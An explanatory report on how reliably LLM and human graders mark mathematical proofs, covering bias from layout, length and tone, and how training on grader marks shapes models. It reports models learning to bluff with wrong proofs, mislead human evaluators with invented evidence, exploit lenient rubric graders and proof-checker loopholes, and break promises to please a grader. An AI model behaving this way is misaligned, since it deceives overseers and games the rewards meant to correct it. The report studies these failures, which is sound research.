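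False acceptance rates for natural errors also vary widely. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort passed 5% of the flawed proofs in IMO-GradingBench, while GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the wrong university proofs. Part of the difference may come from how wrong the proofs were, since about a third of the flawed olympiad proofs were plainly incorrect, whereas a single small mistake was enough to fail a university proof. The prompt matters too, and one strict version made GPT-5.2 reject so many correct olympiad proofs that its balanced accuracy dropped by 27 points.

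## Whether wording and layout change the mark

The best evidence on whether wording changes the mark comes from rewriting an answer without changing its mathematics and comparing the marks. When researchers can't rewrite the answers, they can compare existing ones and control for quality statistically, for example by testing whether judges favor densely written proofs among those that experts scored equally. This evidence is weaker because the experts' scores may miss some differences between the proofs. A correlation between style and marks that doesn't control for quality is weaker still, because good solutions may look different from bad ones, and then even a perfect grader's marks would correlate with style.

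An experiment that rewrites answers needs to check that their content stayed the same. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of LLM judges in general, some changes only add a note or a citation marker and leave the original text intact, while others edit the prose itself to make it longer or change its tone. For the prose edits, three people rated each of 500 pairs on whether the new version kept the facts and main points and was as good overall. In mathematics, the check must also confirm that the error is still there, because a model that rewrites a flawed solution may correct it, as GPT-4.1-mini sometimes did when it transcribed students' quizzes.

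### A wrong answer in textbook layout

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges on 500 pairs of solutions to grade-school math problems, with one right and one wrong solution in each pair. A Llama model formatted the wrong solution like a textbook, with typeset equations, step headings and labels, and reduced the right one to plain text. The judges then chose between the two.

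Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right solution in 97.6% of pairs, GPT-OSS-120B in 95.2%, and Gemma 4 26B, a small model from Google, in 91.2%. Yin and colleagues do not report how often the judges chose correctly before the rewriting, so the size of the layout effect is unknown. Since accuracy on the original pairs could not have exceeded 100%, the new layout lowered it by at most 2.4 percentage points for Claude, 4.8 for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.8 for Gemma.

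Layout matters little when a judge can easily solve the problem itself, because it doesn't have to rely on appearance. If it is comparing two solutions, different answers also show that at least one is wrong. A judge grading a single university proof has neither advantage, so layout could affect its mark more.

Length may matter more, at least for small judges. Yin and colleagues also used an existing test on grade-school problems, in which preferring the longer answer leads to the wrong choice. Claude chose correctly in 94.0% of 500 pairs, GPT-OSS-120B in 95.0%, and Gemma in 76.4%. This test also has no comparison with answers of equal length, so some of Gemma's errors may be ordinary failures to spot the mistake.

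Studies of LLM judges that are not specific to mathematics suggest that the preference for long answers is not universal and varies in strength. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges preferred answers with added filler, Claude preferred the shorter versions, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All of them preferred the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the same piece of padding produced a bias score of 0.547 in a very small Qwen model but only about 0.13 in the stronger MiniMax models.

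*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compares older and newer judges on the same prompts. In its ordinary length test, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 16 more verdicts per 100 than chance would produce, while five judges from 2026 changed between 0 and 3. But when the better answer was lengthened, the 2026 judges changed 10 to 19 verdicts per 100, compared with 7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 4 for GPT-4o. Length therefore still affects the newer judges. They may have started to penalize padding, which would also be a mistake if the mark is meant to reflect only correctness.

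Yin and colleagues tested confidence and claimed authority only on general-knowledge questions. An assertive tone had little effect, and judges chose the right answer in 92% to 99% of pairs. Citing nonexistent studies in the wrong answer had a much larger effect. Claude then chose correctly in 78.8% of pairs and Gemma in 51.0%, which is about chance.

For mathematics, *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that remarks with no mathematical content could raise LLM judges' scores for wrong solutions by up to 8%, and that instructions to the judges did not remove the effect. Even without these remarks, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the wrong solutions average scores between 3.88 and 4.40 on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the set of problems. Some partial credit may be fair for a solution with one mistake. A rise of 8% adds only about 0.3 points to these averages, so most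 of the marks the wrong solutions received had nothing to do with the remarks.

### Assertive answers and human readers

The closest experiment with human graders, reported in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), did not involve mathematics. Five language models summarized news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic in some replies, and authoritative and persuasive in others. Crowdworkers were told to look facts up online and mark whether each reply contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The rates below exclude replies that refused to answer.

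| Style of reply | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the replies became more assertive, the crowdworkers reported fewer errors while the researchers found more. Even if every reply the crowdworkers flagged was wrong, they caught at most about 57% of the wrong replies in the cautious style and 9% in the assertive style. Complicated language had no comparable effect. Crowdworkers reported errors in 5.1% of replies in simple words and 4.4% of replies full of technical terms.

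The researchers' rates are rough, because 300 checked replies across five styles leave only about 60 for each, so the true error rate may not have risen at all. The crowdworkers' rates are more precise, with about 300 replies per style before exclusions, and the drop from 7.1% to 2.2% is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less certain that tone alone caused the drop. The models wrote a new reply for each style, so the content changed along with the tone. Hosking and colleagues noticed that cautious replies tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. Their own check measured roughly how many errors the replies contained, but not how hard those errors were to spot. The same mistake may be harder to spot among many confident details than in a short reply. Presenting the same claims in two tones would have separated the effect of tone from that of content.

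In mathematics, the effect could be smaller for readers who know the subject, because they can check a solution without looking anything up. It could be larger for readers who can't follow the algebra and have little to go on except the presentation, like the trainee teachers who accepted flawed proofs in a traditional two-column layout.

An experiment on mathematics would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false acceptance rate from 50% to 60%, researchers would need nearly 400 judgments of wrong answers in each style. The Estonian high-school students made 144 such judgments altogether.

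### Preferring the stronger model's wrong answer

Style might also influence a judge that compares answers by different models. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) paired eight language models' worked answers to grade-school, multiple-choice and competition problems. They asked LLM judges whether both answers, only one or neither was correct.

When exactly one of the two answers was right, the two best judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 14B, identified it in 66% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of problems. A judge's accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the stronger model of the pair had written the right answer, but was often below 20% when the weaker model had. The gap in ability between the two answering models accounted for more than 78% of the variation in the judges' accuracy.

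Stephan and colleagues suggest that stronger models mislead the judges by writing more convincingly. They did not rewrite the answers to test this, and there are other explanations. A stronger model's mistakes may be subtler. The judges may also have agreed with its answers, regardless of style, because they worked the problems out themselves and made the same mistakes.

Preferring the stronger model may even be reasonable. Suppose one model solves 90% of problems, another solves 60%, and their successes are independent. The stronger model alone is right on 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of problems, and the weaker one alone on 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. A judge that can't check the mathematics but recognizes the stronger model's style can always choose that model. It will be right on 36 of every 42 problems that exactly one model solves, or 86%. But it will be wrong whenever only the weaker model is right, an extreme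 version of the pattern Stephan and colleagues found.

This is a sensible guess about who is right, but it isn't a mark for the answer, because it would be the same whatever the answer said. A teacher who can't follow a proof may reasonably bet that the best student in the class got it right, but the teacher still hasn't graded the proof.

Such a guess is good enough for ranking models, and the large judges consistently chose more answers from the stronger model in each pair. It is much less useful for finding the right answer to a particular problem. A judge that always took the stronger model's answer would only match that model's accuracy. Taking the real judges' choices improved on that accuracy by an average of just 0.3 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.9 for Qwen 2.5 14B. On average, having the judge model solve the problem too and taking a majority vote of the three answers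 worked at least as well.

The guess also fails if style is a poor sign of ability. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, measured qualities such as how concise a model's solutions were and how much they relied on heavy calculation. Most of these qualities were only weakly related to the model's accuracy. The researchers compared only correct solutions because they had noticed that models often write elegant-looking but wrong proofs when they fail to solve a problem. Prompts could also make a model's proofs more concise or easier to follow, although each model largely kept its recognizable style.

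Stephan and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to predict the judges' verdicts from the two answers without following the mathematics. The classifiers used either the words themselves or only sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb. Those using words matched the judges' verdicts in 71% to 76% of cases, and those using parts of speech did so in 69% to 73%. The researchers conclude that judges decide largely independently of the reasoning.

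Their result doesn't establish this, because style would also partly predict the verdicts of a judge that checked every answer perfectly. In the example above, a perfect judge would choose the stronger model in 86% of the cases with one right answer. A classifier that only recognized that model's style would match the judge in 86% of those cases. A classifier could also match many verdicts by always predicting the most common one.

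### Dense notation and higher marks

The evidence on layout in university proofs is also correlational. Gonzalez and colleagues compared the judges' scores with how densely each proof used LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics. Denser proofs tended to get higher scores from Qwen 2.5 Max (r = 0.169) and Llama 4 Maverick (r = 0.157), but GPT-5.2 Pro showed no clear relationship (r = −0.036). Gonzalez and colleagues interpret the two positive results as "proof by intimidation", in which a judge rewards a proof for looking difficult.

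Both correlations are small. Their squares give the share of the variation in scores associated with density, 2.9% for Qwen and 2.5% for Llama. Qwen would give the denser of two randomly chosen proofs the higher score roughly 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. The correlations are statistically significant mainly because there were more than 1,300 proofs. An effect of this size can't explain why Llama 4 Maverick passed three quarters of the wrong proofs.

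The published comparison also does not account for the quality of the proofs, although the same researchers' test for same-family bias did. Dense proofs might be better, or they might come from subjects in which Qwen and Llama give generous marks for other reasons.

GPT-5.2 Pro's result makes the first explanation, that denser proofs were better, less likely. Its scores were the closest to the experts', so they should also have risen with density if that explanation were true. Some judges may therefore give a little extra credit for dense notation, but confirming this would require an experiment that varies the notation of the same proof.

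### Telling graders to ignore polish

The simplest remedy for a judge swayed by polish is an instruction to disregard it. Yin and colleagues tested this by adding a warning about the particular bias to the judge's prompt. They also tested a review, in which the judge checks its first verdict for signs of that bias and then decides again. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer in the two mathematical tests.

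| Judge and test | Ordinary prompt | With a warning | With a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, layout | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, layout | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B, layout | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, length | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, length | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B, length | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |

The warning made no useful difference. All three judges did worse on layout with it, by two to four pairs out of 500, which could be chance. The review helped in all six cases. It halved Gemma's errors on layout and cut its errors on length by nearly two thirds. Feedback from a separate model trained to detect biased verdicts made all three judges worse on layout.

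Warnings sometimes help. On the general-knowledge questions with invented citations, a warning raised Claude's success rate from 78.8% to 90.6%, while a review raised it only to 84.4%. Perhaps a judge can easily ignore a citation once the prompt mentions it, whereas a warning about layout doesn't help it find an arithmetic mistake.

A judge could have improved after the review by distrusting polish, without checking anything, because the better-presented answer in the layout pairs was always wrong and choosing by length also always led to the wrong answer. Such a judge would also reject correct answers for being well presented, much as the Estonian students rejected more correct answers after their lesson on ChatGPT's faults. Blanket distrust is probably not the whole explanation, since the warning named the same biases and did not produce such gains. But only pairs in which the polished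 answer is right could show whether it explains the improvement.

The review also worked best when the prompt named the problem. When Claude looked for "any systematic bias", it chose correctly in 94.8% of the length pairs, hardly more than the 94.0% without a review. Listing seven possible biases raised this to 97.8%, close to the 98.6% Claude reached when the prompt mentioned only length. A list may therefore be practical for someone who doesn't know in advance what might mislead the judge.

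Instructions did not fully work on people either. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge each kind of error separately, and gave the example of a reply that is accurate but irrelevant. They then mixed in some replies to a different question. The crowdworkers rightly called these irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although relevance has no bearing on whether a statement is true. Seeing that a reply was irrelevant apparently made them judge its accuracy more harshly. Collins and colleagues' ratings of mathematical replies may have the same problem.

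Another remedy is to remove differences in style before grading. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how MathArena, a platform that tests language models on mathematics, did this for the 2026 USAMO. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote every proof in the same formal style, cutting repetition but keeping the mathematics. The researchers checked that it followed these instructions. Three LLM judges graded the rewritten proofs, and people then reviewed every solution. The table gives each model's share of the available points.

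| Author of the proofs | After human review | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

Two of the judges were still far too generous to the weaker sets of proofs. Differences in style between the authors are unlikely to be the reason, because the rewriting had largely removed them. GPT-5.4 gave the same texts almost exactly the reviewed scores, so the other two judges seem to have missed or excused errors that it caught. The reviewed scores are not fully independent of the judges, since the reviewers read the judges' explanations. For the two geometry problems, the reviewers also assumed that the three judges had together found every fault. If all three missed one, the true scores were lower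 than the reviewed scores and the overmarking was worse.

Rewriting every proof in formal language with neat formulas puts their authors on equal terms, but it may also raise all the marks if that style makes a judge more generous. Grading each proof a second time as bare lines of algebra would show how much the style raises the marks.

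## What models learn when graders' marks are the training signal

If developers train a model on a grader's marks, the grader's mistakes affect the model's later answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem and the grader scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. A wrong answer that passes gets the same score as a correct one, so whatever helps wrong answers pass also becomes more common.

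### When a wrong proof earns more than an honest answer

Suppose a model can prove a theorem only for even numbers. An honest answer gives that proof and admits that the odd case is missing, and the marking scheme awards it 0.25 out of 1. The model could instead write a proof that looks complete but contains a false step in the odd case. This earns 1 if the grader misses the step and 0 otherwise. At a false acceptance rate of 40%, close to GPT-5.2 Pro's rate on university proofs, the wrong proof earns an average of

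0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4.

The honest answer has a higher expected mark than the wrong proof only if the false acceptance rate is below 25%. Under pass-or-fail marking, the honest answer gets zero, so the wrong proof has the higher expected mark whenever the false acceptance rate is above zero.

The effect on training also depends on the other answers in the group, and training encourages bluffing most on problems the model can't solve. On such a problem, half of the model's answers might be honest and half wrong but complete-looking. The average mark would be 0.325, and training would favor the wrong proofs. On an easier problem, half of the answers might be correct, a quarter honest and a quarter wrong. The average would rise to about 0.66, and both kinds of unsuccessful answer would tend to become rarer.

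The false acceptance rate can also rise during training, even if the grader never changes. If a grader often skips routine-looking steps, wrong proofs with errors in those steps pass more often than other wrong proofs, and training makes them more common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment with a checker that examined only the last part of each final answer. Wrong answers that got this part right earned the same reward as correct ones.

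Too large a reward for honesty can teach a model to stop attempting problems. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, compared an unchecked claim that always earns b with an attempt that earns r if a checker accepts it. If the checker accepts a share p of attempts, they earn pr on average, so the model should learn to make the unchecked claim when b is greater than pr. In a test on school mathematics, the unchecked claim was "I don't know". The model answered 70.1% of the training problems correctly before this training, so by this rule it should stop trying if "I don't know" earns more than about 0.70 of a full mark. The rule worked fairly well across seven set-ups, most of them in logic and programming. The model never abandoned its attempts when they initially earned more than the unchecked claim, and it sometimes kept trying when they earned slightly less, because its attempts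 improved during training.

### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In RLHF, the reward is usually an automatic score that approximates people's judgments. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs.

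For the reading task, 35 evaluators saw the passage and the model's argument and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. For the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows their false acceptance rates on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

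| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, score based on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, score based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Human approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so reduced effort doesn't explain the rise in approval.

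In the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. In the programming task, their wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote. These programs also had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on tests and less on reading the code. Graders' marks therefore don't always reward polish, since training made these programs less readable while making their errors harder to find.

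The programming result is the closer parallel to mathematics, because testing a program on a few inputs is like testing a formula on a few small cases. Suppose a question asks for the largest number of regions into which a circle can be divided by drawing straight lines between every pair of n points on it. For n from 1 to 5, the answers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which match the formula 2^(n−1). But six points give at most 31 regions, and the formula gives 32. A grader who checked only the first five cases would mark the formula correct, and training on that grader's marks would reward the model for giving it.

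The reading result is harder to apply to mathematics because evaluators could not check everything in a long passage within three minutes, whereas a mathematical solution usually contains most of what a knowledgeable reader needs to check it. The increases may also differ in size for experts with more time or for today's much stronger models. Because training changed the content of the answers as well as their style, the experiment doesn't show how much the wording contributed.

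### School mathematics in 45 seconds

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in mathematics. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but it began solving each problem several ways in one answer, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible.

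The researchers recruited 75 people to grade solutions and gave them 45 seconds for each. They excluded four whose verdicts were no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments. The graders became slower and less accurate as the model's training for correctness continued. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-verifier games improve legibility*, reports that graders made nearly twice as many errors on highly trained solutions as on less trained ones. These errors include rejections of correct solutions, so the figure is not a false acceptance rate. The time limit probably also contributed to the errors, since longer solutions take longer to read.

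In a second method, checkability training, a much smaller model learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The larger model was then rewarded for solutions that convinced the small model, which had to be correct when it acted as a helpful solver and wrong when it acted as a "sneaky" one. The researchers then added the sneaky solutions to the training examples for a new small model and repeated the process over several rounds.

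People became more accurate and faster at judging the helpful solver's solutions over these rounds. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as those from the model before training, and the solver was much more accurate than that model. It still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes avoiding this loss by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions so that they are easy to check.

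The sneaky solver's mistakes became subtler, and checkers' accuracy on them fell from round to round. The accuracy result comes from a pilot study with 10 checkers who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected it.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the solver only for convincing the small checker model. In many runs, the solver's accuracy on the training problems eventually fell below 20%. Adding the solver's wrong solutions to the checker's training generally made it harder to exploit, and some of the larger checkers then withstood 8,000 further training steps.

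### Exact answer checks ignore the steps

Many mathematical problems have a known final answer, which a program can compare with the model's. A confident tone or neat layout can't change the result, so rewarding the model on this basis removes the incentive to please a grader. Wen and colleagues found some support for this idea when they repeated their training with exact rewards. Correctness improved, and false acceptances rose much less than in the original training. On the reading task, evaluators more often said they were unsure, because the training had not rewarded convincing explanations.

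Giving the grader the correct answers to even a few problems may help prevent training from reducing accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on its own evaluations of its answers improved at first, but its accuracy later dropped sharply while its reward kept rising. Including the true answer in the evaluation for 1% of the problems prevented this drop.

An exact answer check gives the same reward to a sound solution and a lucky one. Mang and colleagues, who count "miracle steps" as one kind of unsound solution, tested whether a model trained this way could produce answers without any working. For 83% of the problems on which it had used a miracle step, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses, compared with 63% for other kinds of unsound solution. The researchers suspect that the model remembers some answers from its earlier training.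 If so, an exact check reinforces the habit of jumping to a remembered answer by giving it full marks.

The reward is also too coarse to distinguish correct steps from wrong ones. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by a small Qwen model. In solutions with a correct final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong but received the same reward as the correct ones. When the final answer was wrong, 49.9% of the steps were correct but were penalized the same as the wrong ones.

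Training can also stop improving the reasoning once every answer is right. If all the answers in a group get full marks, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, saw this when they trained a model to explain decisions about computer access. A reward for the right decision gave no learning signal in 137 of 150 training steps, although many of the reasons were still wrong.

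### Giving marks for the working

Mang and colleagues replaced the answer check with a reward for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a small model learned to use these schemes to score solutions from 0 to 10. Training on these scores cut the number of miracle steps from 175 to 50. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the share of problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini judged which solutions were sound, but its judgments had agreed well with human experts' (F1 of 0.90).

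The new reward still had weaknesses. In a test of the scoring model, 17.6% of the solutions that reached the correct answer and scored 10 out of 10 were unsound. Errors that did not affect the final answer also rose from 67 to 118 after training. The researchers attribute the increase to longer solutions, which have more steps that could go wrong.

A lenient grader can undo the benefit of a detailed scheme. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this on medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of points the grader had just begun to award that three stronger models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

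The graders often awarded a point when an answer met only one of two requirements, or when they had filled in a claim the answer never made. LLM judges of olympiad proofs also filled gaps in arguments. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder version of the problem, in which a model increasingly asserted that its answer met the marking scheme even when the requested derivation was missing, and the judge could still give such answers high marks.

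A better grader helps only as far as the marking scheme covers what matters. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, strong judges using the scheme preferred the trained model's answers, while strong judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct. A mathematical scheme that rewarded each expected step, whether or not it was valid, could have the same effect.

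Training also requires many marks, which limits the choice of grader. To train a small proof-writing model, *QED-Nano* (2026) looked for a fast grader whose marks were close to those of human graders.

### Training the grader along with the model

Proofs often have no final answer to check, so a model that learns to write them needs a grader that can assess the argument. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained such a grader on proofs that experts had marked 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the grader earned its reward for matching the expert's mark, regardless of the reasons it gave. It could therefore get full reward for failing a flawed proof over a fault it had invented. Tests with planted errors found the same kind of lucky rejection.

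A second model checked whether the grader's criticisms were real and justified the mark. Adding this check raised the average quality of the criticisms, as scored by the second model, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the marks less accurate.

They then trained a model to write a proof and assess it. Its reward was

0.76 × (mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (mark for the self-assessment).

The self-assessment earned credit for agreeing with the grader's mark and for naming real faults. Suppose the proof is wrong, and the grader misses the error with probability f, giving a mark of 1 if it misses the error and 0 if it catches it. A model that claims the proof is correct earns f on average. A model that accurately describes the error earns 0.76f + 0.24(1 − f), which is more when f is below 50%. But both amounts increase with f, so the model still earns more from errors that the grader is more likely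 to miss.

Shao and colleagues therefore kept retraining the grader on the model's new proofs. They ran many separate checks of each proof and had the second model review any criticisms. A proof got full marks only if no check found a confirmed fault. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human marking entirely.

Experts then marked the best proofs from a large search. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. Training on a grader's marks can therefore produce a model that writes correct proofs of hard problems. Those proofs had gone through many rounds of revision and up to 64 checks each, so the results don't measure how often the grader would pass a wrong proof in a single reading.

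Repeated revision can create some of the same pressure as training. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* suggests that when a model keeps revising a proof in response to a grader's objections, it can end up with a flawed proof that looks fine to that grader.

A computer can check the steps of a formal proof exactly. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), a model wrote proofs in the formal language Lean and earned rewards for valid steps as well as complete proofs. But the surrounding software also has to be sound. During the training of *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the pass rate jumped at around the 80th training step because the model was exploiting loopholes in the checking process. After the researchers repaired the reward and resumed training from that step, the exploitation largely stopped.

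### Following what the grader is thought to want

A model can learn habits that happen to score well, or it can learn to work out what its grader wants and provide that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found evidence of the second in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other said the reverse. If the grader's preferences didn't affect a model's behavior, the copy trained on the first set should be no more likely than the other to favor finishing the task over honesty.

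In one test, the model could finish a programming task only by breaking an explicit promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. Across 14 programming tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on coding style. Their responses to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

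None of these tests involved mathematics, and the versions of o3 had not gone through the safety training given to released models. If the behavior carries over to mathematics, the same model might write a careful partial proof when it expects the grader to check every step, and a wrong proof that looks complete when it expects the grader to skim. Its error rate under close examination would then be a poor estimate of its error rate elsewhere.

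## Wrong answers that received top marks

Some researchers have published graders' mistakes in enough detail for a reader to check the mathematics. Gonzalez and colleagues provide the fullest record, with comments by experts and LLM judges on the same university proofs. Their pass mark is 0.9 out of 1. The LLM judges scored each proof before commenting on it, so their comments may not mention everything they detected.

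### A false claim about polynomials

Abstract algebra problem 38 concerns K[x, y], the polynomials in x and y with coefficients in a field K, such as the real numbers. Judging by the graders' comments, solvers had to prove that K[x, y]/(p) is an integral domain exactly when the polynomial p is irreducible. In K[x, y]/(p), two polynomials count as equal if they differ by a multiple of p. An integral domain is a system in which two nonzero elements never multiply to zero. For example, p = xy is not irreducible because it factors into x times y, and K[x, y]/(xy) is not an integral domain because x and y are nonzero there but their product is zero.

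The statement fails at p = 0. The quotient of K[x, y] by 0 is K[x, y] itself, which is an integral domain even though 0 is not irreducible. Adding "for nonzero p" corrects the statement.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 missed this exception, and its proof also falsely asserted that K[x, y] is a principal ideal domain, a system in which every ideal consists of the multiples of a single element. An ideal is a set that stays closed when you add its members or multiply them by anything in the system. The ideal (x, y) consists of all polynomials of the form xa + yb, where a and b are in K[x, y]. If these were the multiples of one polynomial g, then g would divide both x and y. Only nonzero constants do that, so the ideal would contain 1. But every polynomial xa + yb equals 0 at x = y = 0, so 1 is not in the ideal.

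An expert gave this proof 0.0, but GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 and Qwen 2.5 Max all gave it 0.9. None of their comments mentions the false assertion. Qwen's only criticism was that the proof omitted the fact that polynomials in K[x, y] factor uniquely into irreducible ones. According to the expert, that fact appears in a parenthesis right after the false assertion.

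Unique factorization holds in K[x, y], and it is all the argument needs. The judges seem to have replaced the false reason with the true one, much as other judges filled gaps in olympiad proofs. The expert's zero may be harsh for a single isolated mistake, but even the usual 0.75 would be a fail.

Gonzalez and colleagues overstate the problem when they describe the judges as blind to the falsehood of the statement. GPT-5.2 Pro pointed out that the proof ignored the case of constant p, including 0, but treated this as a minor gap. Grok 4 made a worse mistake in grading Gemini 3.0 Pro's solution, which did assume that p was neither zero nor constant. The judge deducted a tenth of the marks because the problem had not stated this assumption, while agreeing that the assumption was necessary to avoid counterexamples.

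### Penalties for a correct counterexample

Algorithms problem 19 also asks for a proof of a false statement. A spanning tree joins all the points of a network without forming a cycle, and a minimum spanning tree does so with the smallest total weight. Solvers had to prove that a network has only one minimum spanning tree exactly when two conditions hold:

1. However the points are split into two groups, there is a single lightest edge between the groups.
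2. Every cycle has a single heaviest edge.

GPT-5 Pro showed that condition 1 is not necessary with a triangle whose edges have weights 1, 1 and 2. The two light edges form the only minimum spanning tree, with weight 2, since the other two trees each weigh 3. But if one group contains only the corner where the light edges meet, both edges leading out of it have weight 1.

DeepSeek-V3 accepted this counterexample but gave the solution only 0.75, because the problem had asked for a proof. Gemini 3.0 Pro gave a different counterexample, a path of two equal edges, and DeepSeek-V3 gave that solution 0.5 in one grading and 0.75 in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to prove the false statement. An expert had given that attempt 0.0, but DeepSeek-V3 gave it the same two marks as Gemini's solution.

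However, after refuting the original statement, GPT-5 Pro's solution included a purported proof that condition 2 alone is equivalent to having a single minimum spanning tree, which is also false. In a graph with edges AB, AC and CD of weight 1 and edges BC and DA of weight 2, the three edges of weight 1 form the only minimum spanning tree, but the cycle A–B–C–D–A has two heaviest edges, BC and DA.

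The expert noticed this and gave the solution 0.25. DeepSeek-V3 accepted the false equivalence, so it deducted marks for the correct part of the solution and missed the error. GPT-5.2 Pro came closer. It identified the proof's false assumption that a spanning tree leaves out only one edge of a given cycle, but judged the argument repairable. In the four-point network, the tree leaves out both BC and DA, and the argument can't be repaired because its conclusion is false.

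According to the judges' comments, Gemini 3.0 Pro's solution also claimed that condition 2 is necessary. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each gave that solution a passing score of 0.9, although Claude gave it 0.75 in its other grading. Claude also rejected the valid counterexample because, it said, any spanning tree had to contain both edges of the path. This is true, and it is why the path has only one spanning tree.

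Human experts may have made a similar mistake. On abstract algebra problem 26, they gave GPT-5 Pro a score of 0.0 and commented that its solution "states the claim is false". In comments on three other solutions to that problem, they wrote that something was wrong with the problem statement, so GPT-5 Pro may have been right.

### Two errors in otherwise orderly proofs

In the next two cases, OpenAI's o3-deep-research made a central error in its proof. Both times, an expert scored the proof 0.25, while Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max scored it 0.9.

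Algorithms problem 5 is about a network in which every point has d neighbors. Each point survives independently with probability 1/(2d²), and the task is to show that the surviving points probably form only small connected groups. The o3 proof relies on the claim that any given point belongs to at most d(d − 1)^(L−1) connected groups of L points. This claim is false for a long ring, where every point has two neighbors. With d = 2 the formula gives 2 for every L, but a point on the ring belongs to three connected groups of three, since it can be the first, middle or last member.

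Llama described the derivation of this count as accurate. Gemini 3 Pro flagged the count as wrong but gave the proof 0.75, because a larger, correct count would still lead to the result. That may be a reasonable view of the proof's value, but the proof still fails under it. The expert gave more weight to the faulty count being the main step.

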